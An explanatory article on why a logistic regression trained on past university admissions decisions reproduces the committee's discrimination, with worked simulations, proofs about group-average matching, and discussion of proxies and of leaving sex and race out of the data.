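# Why a logistic regression trained on past admissions decisions repeats past discrimination

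## What is a logistic regression on past admissions decisions?

A logistic regression is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of recorded facts. A university can fit one to its own admissions files, which show what each past applicant submitted and whether the admissions committee admitted them. For any new applicant, the model estimates how likely that committee would have been to admit someone with the same record. The university can then rank new applicants by this estimate, or send only the doubtful cases to human readers.

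If the committee favoured one group over another, such as men over women, its files contain that preference along with its other criteria. In *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) warned that models trained on such records "may inherit discriminatory policies from past decisions", and proposed ways to correct a model after fitting. Their main illustration is a simulated admissions committee with a known bias, simple enough to check with a calculator. Their later journal version, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), evaluates the corrections on data about admissions, income, credit and recidivism.

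### What the files record

The university fits the model to training data, a table with one row per past applicant. One column holds the sensitive attribute S, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not decide admission. Other columns hold the qualifications A, which here means every recorded attribute apart from S, including test scores and school grades but also postcodes and hobbies. The last column holds the historical decision Y, which is 1 if the committee admitted the applicant and 0 if it did not.

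In machine learning, Y is called the label, the answer that a well-trained model should reproduce. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook on language technology, refers to "correct" and "gold" labels. Those terms are reasonable for its main example, sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, because most people would agree on which a review is. In the admissions data, however, a 0 in the last column means only that the committee rejected the applicant. The applicant may still have been a strong candidate, and no other column records how good they really were.

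A logistic regression trained on past admissions decisions copies the informal judgements that people made. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this from turning an office's written rules into software and from training a model to predict an outcome the office cares about, such as students' later grades. The chapter describes two dangers of copying past judgements. The result looks objective, so people examine it less closely than they would examine the committee. The model can also reach the same decisions as people for different reasons. For example, a program that grades essays may agree with the teachers because it rewards sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the essay makes sense.

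It is hard to measure how far the label differs from merit, because real files contain no independent record of merit. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) therefore uses real applications to a large master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20 points, and treats those scores as the truth about each applicant. The study adds an error that depends on the applicant's group and trains models on the distorted scores. The researchers can make the distortion as large as they like and compare the top-ranked applicants with those the original scores would favour. The officers' scores are also judgements, so their accuracy is an assumption of the experiment.

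### From a record to a probability

With one test score and one sensitive attribute, the model is a single line:

P(admit) = σ(β0 + βA·a + βS·s)

Here a is the applicant's test score, and s is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The coefficients β0, βA and βS are the same for every applicant. The intercept, β0, is the value of the sum when a and s are both zero. Each additional unit of test score adds βA to the sum, and at a given score, being a man adds βS. If βS is zero, a man and a woman with the same score get the same probability.

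The sum inside the brackets can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The function σ, known as the sigmoid or logistic function, converts the sum into a probability using the formula σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. A sum of zero becomes a probability of one half, large positive sums approach 1, and large negative sums approach 0.

The sum z is the natural logarithm of the odds of admission, called the log-odds, which makes the coefficients easier to interpret. If the probability of admission is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, or four to one in favour.

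| Log-odds | Odds of admission | Probability of admission |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |

If βS is 1, every man gets one extra unit of log-odds, whatever his score, so his odds of admission are about 2.7 times those of a woman with the same score. This raises the probability of admission most for borderline applicants. A borderline candidate goes from 50% to 73%, while a strong one goes from 88% to 95%.

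The formula assumes that the effect of sex is the same at every score, which may not be true of a real committee. If the committee favoured men only among applicants with poor scores, a single βS would average over all scores and describe the pattern badly. The usual fix is to add a term that lets the effect of sex vary with the score.

### Choosing the coefficients

A computer finds the β's by maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the coefficients that make the committee's actual decisions as probable as possible.

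A case with only two past applicants shows the idea. The committee admitted one and rejected the other. Some set of coefficients gives them admission probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, so the probability it assigns to the real outcome (yes, then no) is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A rival set gives 0.6 and 0.5, and assigns the real outcome a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Maximum likelihood prefers the coefficients that yield 0.56. With thousands of applicants the product becomes too small to handle comfortably, so software adds up logarithms instead and looks for the largest value of

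Σ [ y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

where the sum runs over all past applicants, y is the historical decision and p is the model's probability for that applicant. Only one of the two terms survives in each row: log p for someone the committee admitted, log(1 − p) for someone it rejected. A confident wrong guess costs a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case in which the model gives the positive answer a probability of 0.70: the penalty, the negative of the logarithm, is about 0.36 if the label is positive and 1.2 if it is negative.

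In logistic regression, the total penalty as a function of the coefficients is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill does not get stuck at an inferior solution. If the fitted model favours men, a failed search is therefore an unlikely explanation. The fitting takes no account of merit and judges the coefficients only by how well the model's predictions agree with the past decisions in column Y.

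### Where unfairness gets in

An admissions committee can treat equal applicants unequally, for example by being more likely to admit a man than a woman with the same test score. The regression is trained with the committee's decisions as its labels, so the labels contain the same unfairness.

It can also arise years before anyone applies. If a school steers girls away from advanced mathematics, or if families in one group can rarely afford test coaching, then group membership has already affected applicants' qualifications before the committee sees their files. A committee that never looks at S and rewards only high scores will pass that disadvantage on. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates these possibilities in a college admissions example, which treats bias in applicants' scores on the SAT, an American entrance test, as one case and bias in the target variable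 as another. It further divides bias in the scores into historical bias, where past disadvantage has produced a real difference between groups, and measurement bias, where the recorded score misstates what it should measure.

Wang and colleagues also use two related terms from United States discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disadvantages one group more than others. The classic disparate impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs, which excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because workers did not need a diploma to do those jobs.

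Either of these mechanisms, or both together, could produce a difference in admission rates between men and women, so we can't tell from the difference alone which is at work. To distinguish them, we need an account of which factors influence which others.

### Three variables and three arrows

Wang and colleagues give that account as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In their graph, arrows run from sex (S) to the test score (A) and from the score to the committee's decision (Y). A third arrow runs directly from S to Y and represents the committee's response to the applicant's sex as such.

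Leaving an arrow out of the graph is also a claim. Here, the claim is that nothing outside the graph influences both the test score and the decision. The graph would be wrong if a famous school raised its pupils' scores and also impressed the committee by its name, but the files did not record the school. Conclusions drawn from the graph might then be wrong too.

In the simulation, each arrow has a number attached. Wang and colleagues generate 5,000 applicants, half of them men. Test scores lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and men score 2 points higher on average, which is the arrow from S to A. The simulated committee then admits each applicant with probability

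σ(−1 + 2·a + 1·s)

so the intercept is −1, the effect of the test score is 2, and men receive a bonus of 1 in log-odds.

The printed equation uses scores from 0 to 100, but the probabilities that Wang and colleagues publish follow only if the score a is first divided by 100, so that 85 becomes 0.85. Rescaling an input to run between 0 and 1 is ordinary practice. Without it, a woman with a score of 5 would have log-odds of 9 and be practically certain of a place. With it, a woman with a score of 50 has log-odds of −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, an even chance, and a man with the same score has log-odds of 1, a 73% chance.

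Each test point adds 0.02 to the log-odds of admission, so this committee's bonus for being a man is worth 50 points. The 2-point gap in average scores accounts for only 0.04 in log-odds. Nearly all of the women's disadvantage in this example therefore comes through the direct arrow from S to Y, and very little through the test.

The simulated files record only the final yes or no for each applicant, as real files would. Two women with identical scores may get different decisions, because each decision is drawn at random with the stated probability. The simulation's decision rule, including its coefficients, is known exactly, so anyone can compare a fitted model with it. No such rule is known for a real committee, and most real committees also read essays and letters, which the simulation leaves out.

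### Interventions and counterfactuals

Three applicants serve as test cases for the model. Applicant A (unrelated to the A that stands for qualifications) is a woman with a score of 85. Applicant B differs from her only in being a man, and applicant C only in having a score of 65.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. Suppose all 5,000 applicants were given a score of 85. Sex would no longer influence the score, so we would erase the arrow from S to A, but the group would still be half men and half women, and the committee would decide as before. This differs from selecting the applicants who happened to score 85. Because men score slightly higher, a group selected for a high score tends to contain slightly more men than women, and part of its admission rate reflects the committee's preference for men.

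Intervening on sex is harder to make sense of, because nobody can assign an applicant a different sex as they could a different test paper. One could change the sex entered on the application form and see how the committee responds. A more ambitious approach is to suppose that the applicant had grown up as the other sex, including everything that would have changed in their life as a result.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular applicant if some attribute had been different, according to a stated causal model. For example, if only the gender on applicant A's form were changed from female to male, her score would stay at 85 and her record would be identical to applicant B's. If she had been a man since before the test, with everything else about her as it was, the simulation would add 2 points and she would apply as a man with 87. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner,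 Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness by comparing the actual world with one in which the individual belonged to a different group.

Which of the two questions one asks about applicant A hardly matters when the gap is 2 points, but it would matter a good deal if the gap were 20. Neither question can be answered from admissions files alone, because each applicant appears in them once, with one sex and one decision. The decision the same applicant would have received as the other sex has to be estimated from the causal model, and the estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions about what causes what.

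## Why does the best-fitting model reproduce the committee's bias?

Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the committee's past decisions most probable. If the committee favoured men, coefficients that raise men's predicted probability of admission fit those decisions better than coefficients that don't, so the fitted model reproduces the bias.

### The prediction with the smallest penalty

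Consider all the women with a test score of 85. The simulated committee admits a share q of them, about 0.67. The model has to give all of them the same probability p, because their records are identical. Its penalty is −log p for each woman the committee admitted and −log(1 − p) for each woman it rejected, so the expected penalty per woman is

−q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It equals zero only when p = q, and the penalty rises on either side. The best prediction for these women is therefore the committee's admission rate for them. The same reasoning gives about 0.85 for men with a score of 85.

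A university might prefer to give both groups the same probability. With equal numbers of men and women at this score, the best shared probability is 0.76, halfway between the two rates. Using it raises the average penalty from 0.533 to 0.555. Maximum likelihood selects the model with the lower penalty, even when the difference is this small, so the fitted model treats the sexes differently.

A single model can reach the minimum for every kind of applicant only if its formula can match the committee's rule at every score. Statisticians call such a model correctly specified. The simulation meets this condition because the committee's rule and the regression have the same form. With enough past applicants, the fitted coefficients approach the committee's own, including its bonus for men.

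Models of real decisions only come near the minimum penalty. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that the typical gap between a model's predictions and the actual rates within a group is at most a constant times the square root of the amount by which the model's penalty exceeds the minimum. So as a university improves the fit, the predictions for men and for women each move towards the rates at which the committee admitted them.

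### Why the group averages match

A real committee rarely follows a simple formula, so a regression with one coefficient for the test score may describe its decisions poorly. Even then, the model reproduces the difference between the groups' admission rates, because of a property of the fitting method.

Write applicant i's log-odds as z_i = β0 + βA·a_i + βS·s_i, and the resulting probability as p_i. Applicant i contributes y_i·log p_i + (1 − y_i)·log(1 − p_i) to the total that maximum likelihood makes as large as possible. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), and after some cancelling, the slope of the contribution with respect to z_i is

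y_i·(1 − p_i) − (1 − y_i)·p_i = y_i − p_i

This is the model's error for that applicant. Now raise one coefficient, βj, by a small amount. The log-odds of applicant i change by that amount times x_ij, the applicant's entry in column j of the data. The entry is 1 for the intercept, the test score for βA, and 1 or 0 for βS. At the best fit, no small change to any coefficient can improve the total, so for every column j

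Σ (y_i − p_i)·x_ij = 0

These equations are the first-order conditions. Ordinary linear regression has very similar ones, as StatLect's *Logistic regression*, an online lecture, points out.

The intercept's column contains a 1 for everyone, so its equation requires the errors of all applicants to add up to zero. Teaching notes from Johns Hopkins express this as observed successes equalling expected successes. In the column for sex, only men have a 1, so the men's errors must also add up to zero. Subtracting this equation from the first shows that the women's errors do too. The average predicted probability among men therefore equals the share of men the committee admitted, and likewise for women.

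In the simulation, the committee's rule implies admission rates of 50% for women and 72% for men. If the committee admitted 1,250 of 2,500 women and 1,811 of 2,500 men, the model's predicted probabilities sum to exactly 1,250 across all the women and exactly 1,811 across all the men. Rescaling the test score or adding more columns of qualifications cannot change these sums.

The equality holds only for groups that have their own column or can be identified by subtracting columns. A model with one column for sex and another for race matches the rates for women overall and for Black applicants overall, but it may not match the rate for Black women. The equality also holds only for the applicants in the training data, and next year's pool may differ.

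Some fitting methods modify the equations, which makes the match approximate. One example is Firth's method, described in SAS's software manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure*. It adds h_i·(0.5 − p_i) to each applicant's error, where h_i measures how strongly that applicant influences the fit. The h_i sum to the number of coefficients, here three, so the predicted total for men could be off by at most 1.5 places out of 1,811. Other methods pull the coefficients towards zero much harder, which can noticeably weaken the bonus for men but usually weakens the effect of the test score as well.

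### Two applicants with the same score

Applicant A, the woman with a score of 85, has log-odds of −1 + 1.7 + 0 = 0.7 under the committee's rule. Applicant B, the man with the same score, has log-odds of 1.7. The sigmoid converts these to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.85. When Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to their simulated files, the probabilities were 0.67 for A and 0.84 for B. The small difference for B is expected when coefficients are estimated from a limited sample.

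A's odds of admission are about 2 to 1 and B's are about 5.5 to 1. The bonus multiplies the odds by this same factor, e ≈ 2.7, at every score. A man needs a score of only 35 to have the same 67% chance as applicant A.

Adding more files from the same committee makes the estimate of its bias more precise but does not reduce the bias. The StatLect lecture explains that, in a large sample, estimated coefficients are scattered around their true values, and the scatter shrinks as the sample grows. Here the true value of βS is the size of the committee's bonus. With 500 past applicants, 95% of estimates would fall between roughly 0.6 and 1.4. With 5,000 the range narrows to about 0.88 to 1.12, and with 500,000 to about 0.99 to 1.01. The estimate would come down only if the files included decisions made more fairly.

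### From a probability to a decision

The fitted model produces probabilities, which an admissions office usually turns into yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, a cut-off of 0.5 minimizes wrong predictions, but a selective university might set it higher. At 0.75, applicant B is certain to be admitted and applicant A is certain to be rejected, even though the committee would have admitted two out of three women with A's record.

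Under the simulated committee's rule, the effect on the whole applicant pool is even larger. The table gives results for a model that has learned this rule exactly.

| How the university decides | Women who get a place | Men who get a place |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, case by case | 50% | 72% |
| Model with a cut-off of 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Model with a cut-off of 0.75 | 0% | 47% |
| Model's highest-ranked applicants, same number of places as the committee filled | 35% | 87% |

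With a cut-off of 0.75, even a woman with a perfect score is rejected, because the model gives her only a 73% probability of admission. Every man with a score of 55 or more gets in. Ranking the applicants and filling the usual number of places lets some women in, but it still widens the gap between men's and women's admission rates from 22 percentage points to 52.

The gap grows because the committee's decisions were partly random. A woman with a middling score had a reasonable chance of admission, and some such women got in. A cut-off removes this randomness but keeps the committee's preference. The university could instead hold a lottery in which each applicant's chance of admission is their predicted probability, but this would restore the committee's original admission rates along with its original bias.

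### Can the model be fairer than the committee?

A model can arguably improve on the reviewers it imitates by removing their inconsistency. Two reviewers may disagree about the same file, and one reviewer may be stricter before lunch than after. A fitted model gives identical records identical probabilities.

The model learns biases that reviewers share, but opposing biases can cancel out. Suppose that, at a given score, one reviewer admits 60% of women and 80% of men, while another admits 80% of women and 60% of men. If each handles half of the files, a model trained on all of them learns a rate of 70% for both sexes. If both reviewers admit 60% of women and 80% of men, the model learns those rates, and adding more reviewers with the same bias doesn't change them.

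The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from hiring. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand résumés from four years of applications, using more than a million variables, mostly word counts. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications and estimated that roughly 800 candidates had at least a 10% chance of a job offer. A random half of these candidates automatically received an interview, while the company's human screeners evaluated the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

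Candidates whom the algorithm selected but the screeners would have turned down were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both selected, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by the amount of code they added and deleted. Though trained on the company's past records, the algorithm also chose more women, members of racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges than the screeners did.

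The label explains much of this result. The company trained the algorithm to predict job offers, not the screeners' choices, and candidates received offers only after passing interviews with other employees. When a screener let through someone from a group they usually rejected, the interviews showed how good that person was.

Cowgill's theoretical model shows when a screener's inconsistency is enough for an algorithm to overcome the screener's bias. Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses between a stronger candidate, who would pass the interview 60% of the time, and a weaker one, who would pass 30% of the time. The screener prefers the weaker candidate's background but still picks the stronger candidate 40% of the time. The stronger candidate then gets an offer in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases and the weaker one in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. An algorithm that predicts offers would therefore choose the stronger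 candidate every time.

If the screener picks the stronger candidate in only 30% of cases, the figures are 18% and 21%. The algorithm then chooses the weaker candidate every time, which is worse than the screener did. Cowgill proved in general that an algorithm can reduce bias if the screeners are inconsistent enough. If they are too consistent, it entrenches their bias and eliminates the cases where the screener chose the stronger candidate by chance. If the interviewers undervalue the same group strongly enough, no amount of inconsistency among the screeners helps.

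The label in this kind of admissions model is the committee's decision, so the model has no interview result to learn from. In the hiring example, this would be like training the algorithm on the screener's choices. The screener chooses the stronger candidate in 40% or 30% of cases, less than half either way, so the algorithm would always select the weaker one.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves a more general result about models trained to predict a human decision. The more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the less favourable the model's predictions are for that group. This holds even when the decisions contain random error and the decision-maker sees relevant information that the files leave out, as a committee does when it reads letters and essays.

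They illustrated the result with police records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which officers stopped and sometimes searched people in the street. Starting from real searches, they built artificial datasets in which African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of the people searched, keeping the total number of searches constant. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained to predict searches placed more African Americans in the higher-scoring half of the population.

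*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports a similar pattern in a simulation where past discrimination had lowered one group's skills before anyone applied. An uncorrected admissions model produced gaps between the groups in proportion to how much discrimination had lowered those skills.

A model that tests well may still reproduce the committee's bias, because universities usually test how well it predicts past decisions left out of its training. Cowgill showed that this accuracy tends to be highest where human decisions are consistently biased, since consistent decisions are easy to predict. A model that departed from the committee's bias would score lower on this test.

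### A model of real admissions decisions

The algebra and the simulations don't show how closely a model can copy an actual admissions office. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) used 13,248 applications to a selective American university from the 2019–20 admissions cycle. The university had been using SAT and similar scores to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools before its staff read them all. Lee and colleagues examined whether a model of past decisions would sort them better.

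Lee and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small sets of yes-or-no rules and can capture more complicated patterns than a logistic regression. They included applicants' sex and race in the data but left out the main test scores to imitate a test-optional policy. They trained the model on 80% of the applications and tried it on the other 2,650, of which the university had admitted 309. To make the comparison fair, they set the model's top pool at 1,509 applicants, the same size as the test-based pool.

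The model's pool contained 91.9% of the applicants the university eventually admitted, compared with 82.5% for the test-based pool. The composition of the model's pool was also much closer to that of the admitted class. In the table, "underrepresented minorities" is the university's category for certain ethnic groups, and legacy applicants have a family connection to the university.

| Group of applicants | Underrepresented minorities | Women | Legacy applicants |
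|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the test data | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| Top pool by test score | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Top pool by model | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Admitted class | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

Here the university admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the model learned a pattern that favoured women in general, including many whom the university had rejected. Of the 1,509 applicants in the model's top pool, the university had rejected about 1,225, and between 38% and 40% of those were women, compared with 27% of all rejected applicants. The admitted women in the pool therefore do not explain the 40% figure on their own.

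We cannot tell from the figures whether the university gave women a bonus or the women who applied had stronger records. We also cannot tell whether the pattern was desirable. Many people would welcome a pool with more underrepresented minorities but object to one with more legacy applicants, and the model shifted the pool's makeup towards that of the admitted class on both. The university admitted roughly 28 of the 80 legacy applicants in the test data, a rate about three times its overall rate.

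Lee and colleagues also divided the applicants into ten equal pools, ordered by predicted probability, and compared the predicted admission rate in each with the actual one. The two rates agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.998 overall, 0.996 among women, and 0.985 among underrepresented minorities. We would expect this agreement from the argument about the smallest penalty, and it held for applicants who were not in the training data.

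The model reproduced decisions about individuals much less exactly. Its predicted probabilities for successful applicants were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, probably because it had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts or some of the essays. Lee and colleagues therefore recommended showing staff only the pools and having people still read every application. They also warned that careless use of such a model could entrench existing inequities.

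Another limitation is that the model scored each applicant separately, although a university has only so many places. Admitting one cellist may reduce the next cellist's chances, because the orchestra also needs other instruments. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) studies this problem in theory and with data from New York City's high schools.

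A model with a fixed cut-off provably cannot fully represent any process with a fixed number of places, since a strong new applicant can push out someone who would otherwise have got in. Ranking the applicants solves the problem only if the school follows a single ranking. A school that fills half its places by English scores and half by mathematics scores does not follow one, because who loses a place depends on which subject the newcomer is good at.

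In the New York data, the models became less accurate as the applicant pool grew more different from the one in the training data. Accuracy fell more steeply for schools where a new applicant could affect more of the other decisions. A model's predictions can therefore diverge from the decisions its committee would make this year, while the bonus for men in its formula stays the same until someone refits it.

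## Does leaving sex and race out of the data remove the bias?

The fitted model's bonus for men is a single coefficient, βS. A university could remove it by deleting the column for sex and fitting the model again. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and colleagues define as making decisions without explicitly using any protected attribute. This approach takes almost no work and is easy to explain. American universities have little choice about leaving out race, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) that race-conscious admissions are unconstitutional.

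Deleting the sex and race columns removes all of the bias only if the other columns contain no information about sex or race, and they usually contain some.

### What the model estimates without sex

Once the column is gone, a man and a woman with the same qualifications have identical records. The best prediction for both is the committee's admission rate among everyone with that record, which is a weighted average of its rates for the two sexes:

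P(Y = 1 | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(Y = 1 | s, a)

The last term, the rate at which the committee admitted applicants of sex s with qualifications a, still contains the committee's bias. The weight P(s | a) is the proportion of applicants with those qualifications who are of that sex. If men make up the same share at every value of a, the bias raises or lowers everyone's prediction without regard to sex. If the share varies, applicants whose records are typical of men get predictions closer to the men's rate.

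Deleting sex from the simulated admissions data works very well. Every test score between 2 and 100 is equally common among men and women, so the model can't infer sex from the score. It now gives applicants A and B the same probability, 0.76. Over the whole pool, the gap between men's and women's average predictions falls from 22 percentage points to about one. Real admissions files, however, contain hundreds of qualifications rather than just one.

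### A type of school that stands in for sex

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a committee admits 60% of the men and 40% of the women regardless of merit. The only other fact in the files is whether the applicant went to a certain type of school, which 90% of the men and 10% of the women did. The committee ignores this fact.

Nine in ten applicants from these schools are men, so the committee admitted 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of these applicants. Among the other applicants the proportions are reversed, so the rate is 42%. A model given only the type of school predicts exactly these two rates. Its average prediction is 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 42% = 56.4% for men and 43.6% for women, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12.8.

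The type of school never influenced the committee's decisions, but it changes the model's predicted chance of admission by 16 percentage points. It is a proxy, a recorded attribute that carries information about the sensitive one. The model also shifts some of the disadvantage onto different people. It gives a woman from one of these schools a 58% chance, nearly the committee's admission rate for men, and a man from elsewhere a 42% chance.

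The same calculation works for any such flag. If a share m of men and a share w of women have it, and the two groups are equally large, the fraction of the gap that survives is

(m − w)² / [(m + w)(2 − m − w)]

The difference m − w appears twice because it determines both how well the flag reveals an applicant's sex and how much more often men have it. The denominator is 1 when half of all applicants have the flag, as they do here, so the fraction equals (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. If 60% of men and 40% of women had the flag, it would preserve only 4% of the gap.

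A proxy for sex can have a small effect on average but a large effect on a few people. If 10% of women and no men list membership of a women's society, a model that uses this membership preserves about 5% of the committee's gap between men and women. But it gives the women who list it a 40% chance of admission, the same as the committee gave women, while everyone else gets about 50.5%.

Attributes that the committee did consider can also absorb part of the effect of sex. Suppose each extra grade point raises the chance of admission by 2 percentage points and being a man raises it by 20. Suppose also that the share of men among applicants rises by 5 percentage points with each grade point. A linear model without sex then credits each grade point with 2 + 20 × 0.05 = 3 percentage points. A third of that weight comes from the committee's preference for men. Statisticians call this omitted-variable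 bias. *Fair Clustering* (2023) gives a similar example about pay, in which a direct bias against women returns through occupation after the analyst removes gender.

### Many weak proxies

An admissions office could also find and delete columns like the school flag, but this is harder when each column is only weakly related to sex or race. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time were slightly more common among American women. One visit is poor evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together can be strong evidence.

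The table shows how quickly information about an applicant's sex accumulates as flags are added. Each flag applies to 60% of men and 40% of women, and within each sex the flags are unrelated to one another. The last column assumes the model makes the best possible use of the flags.

| Number of flags | Applicants whose sex the flags reveal correctly | Share of the committee's gap that survives |
|---|---|---|
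| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 10 | 73% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% |

Real attributes overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same figures. According to the textbook chapter, a model with enough columns can reconstruct the deleted attribute and make essentially the same predictions as before. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these reconstructions redundant encodings and dismiss unawareness (leaving the attribute out) as ineffective because of them.

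Surnames acted as a proxy for race at St George's, a London medical school that automated its selection of applicants. In GRADE, a computer program used at the University of Texas at Austin, the schools applicants had attended may also have acted as a proxy for sex or race.

A university can check whether its data still reveals sex or race by training a second model to predict them from the remaining columns. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) did this for several datasets, and the second model could identify the sensitive attribute in each. For an income dataset, the researchers also removed the columns most strongly correlated with the sensitive attributes. The models trained to predict income then did so less well, and discrimination remained.

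*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and remove strong proxies. That is reasonable for a surname, which has no bearing on merit. It is harder to decide whether to remove a mark in advanced mathematics, because the mark may reveal an applicant's sex and also show that they can do the course.

### The case for leaving sex out anyway

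Leaving out sex and race can still be an improvement. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, accept that it doesn't guarantee fairness but argue that researchers have dismissed it too quickly. They especially criticize logistic regressions that include the sensitive attribute. Such a model subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds of every member of the disadvantaged group. This matters most for borderline applicants, whose decisions it can change when the cut-off is 0.5.

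When the model trained on the simulated committee's decisions includes sex, a cut-off of 0.5 admits 50% of women and all men. Deleting sex changes those rates to roughly 75% of women and 77% of men, because the cut-off now corresponds to a score of about 25 for everyone. With a cut-off of 0.75, deleting sex changes the rates from 0% of women and 47% of men to about 17% of women and 19% of men.

Höltgen and Oliver found smaller gaps between groups at almost the same accuracy across several datasets and types of model. This is possible because models can be about equally accurate overall while favouring different people, which is called model multiplicity. In Austria, an algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people used gender as an input. Officials defended this by saying that the predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver examined a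 real logistic regression with the same purpose and found that a version without gender would have been fairer and no less effective. They argue that if two models predict equally well, choosing the one with the larger gap needs a justification, and American discrimination law may require the one with the smaller gap.

The simulation has almost no proxies for sex or race, so it shows the effect of leaving sex and race out of the data under the best conditions. Whether an admissions office would see a similar result depends on how many such proxies its files contain and how strong they are.

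### When deletion removes a correction

Including the sensitive attribute sometimes makes a model fairer. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A model that uses only colour overcharges members of that race. If it also uses race, it can correct for their preference for red cars, so removing race introduces unfairness.

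*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports something similar in data on American students. One algorithm predicted low college grades from high-school records alone, and another also used race. The first rated some Black students as high risk who were in fact in the lowest-risk tenth. Test scores and other school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, and only the second algorithm could account for this. A college using it could admit a larger share of minority students with no drop in average grades. However, these algorithms predicted grades, whereas a model trained on past admissions decisions can learn such a correction only if the committee made it.

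Some committees favoured disadvantaged groups. Puelz (2026), in *Racial Preferences at a Texas Medical School*, fitted logistic regressions to more than 11,000 applications to the Texas Tech medical school from 2021 and 2022. African American and Hispanic applicants were more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with similar academic records. Puelz presents this as the kind of racial preference that the Supreme Court has since forbidden. A defender of affirmative action might call it a correction for unequal schooling. Either account would produce the same coefficient, so the regression can't show which is right, and deleting race removes the coefficient in both cases.

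### A ranking model with and without race

Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, measured the effect of such a deletion using 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university over four admissions cycles. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the first three cycles' decisions, then ranked the 15,540 applicants from the fourth, 2022–23, by predicted probability of admission. The top fifth formed the pool that staff would read first.

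They then retrained the model without selected columns. One version omitted 12 columns about race and ethnicity. Another, for comparison, omitted the applicant's intended major. A third omitted everything an applicant can't control, including race, sex, family background and type of school.

| Columns in the model | Underrepresented minorities in top pool | Low-income applicants in top pool | First in family to attend college | Share of pool the university admitted or waitlisted |
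|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| All except intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| All except race and ethnicity | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Only what applicants can control | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Underrepresented minorities made up 16% of applicants and 51% of those admitted. With race included, the model therefore placed about 65% of minority applicants and 11% of everyone else in the top pool. Without race, those shares were about 25% and 19%.

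The average test result in the pool rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. This increase is too small to suggest that the full model had left out many much stronger candidates, at least among applicants who submitted scores. The share admitted or waitlisted is weaker evidence of merit because it measures agreement with the same office's decisions.

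Proxies evidently restored little of the preference for minority applicants here, even though hundreds of other columns remained. This counts against the idea that a model with many columns always reconstructs deleted data. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues had already removed names and contact details, which can be strong clues to race. The groups' other qualifications may also have differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of proxies.

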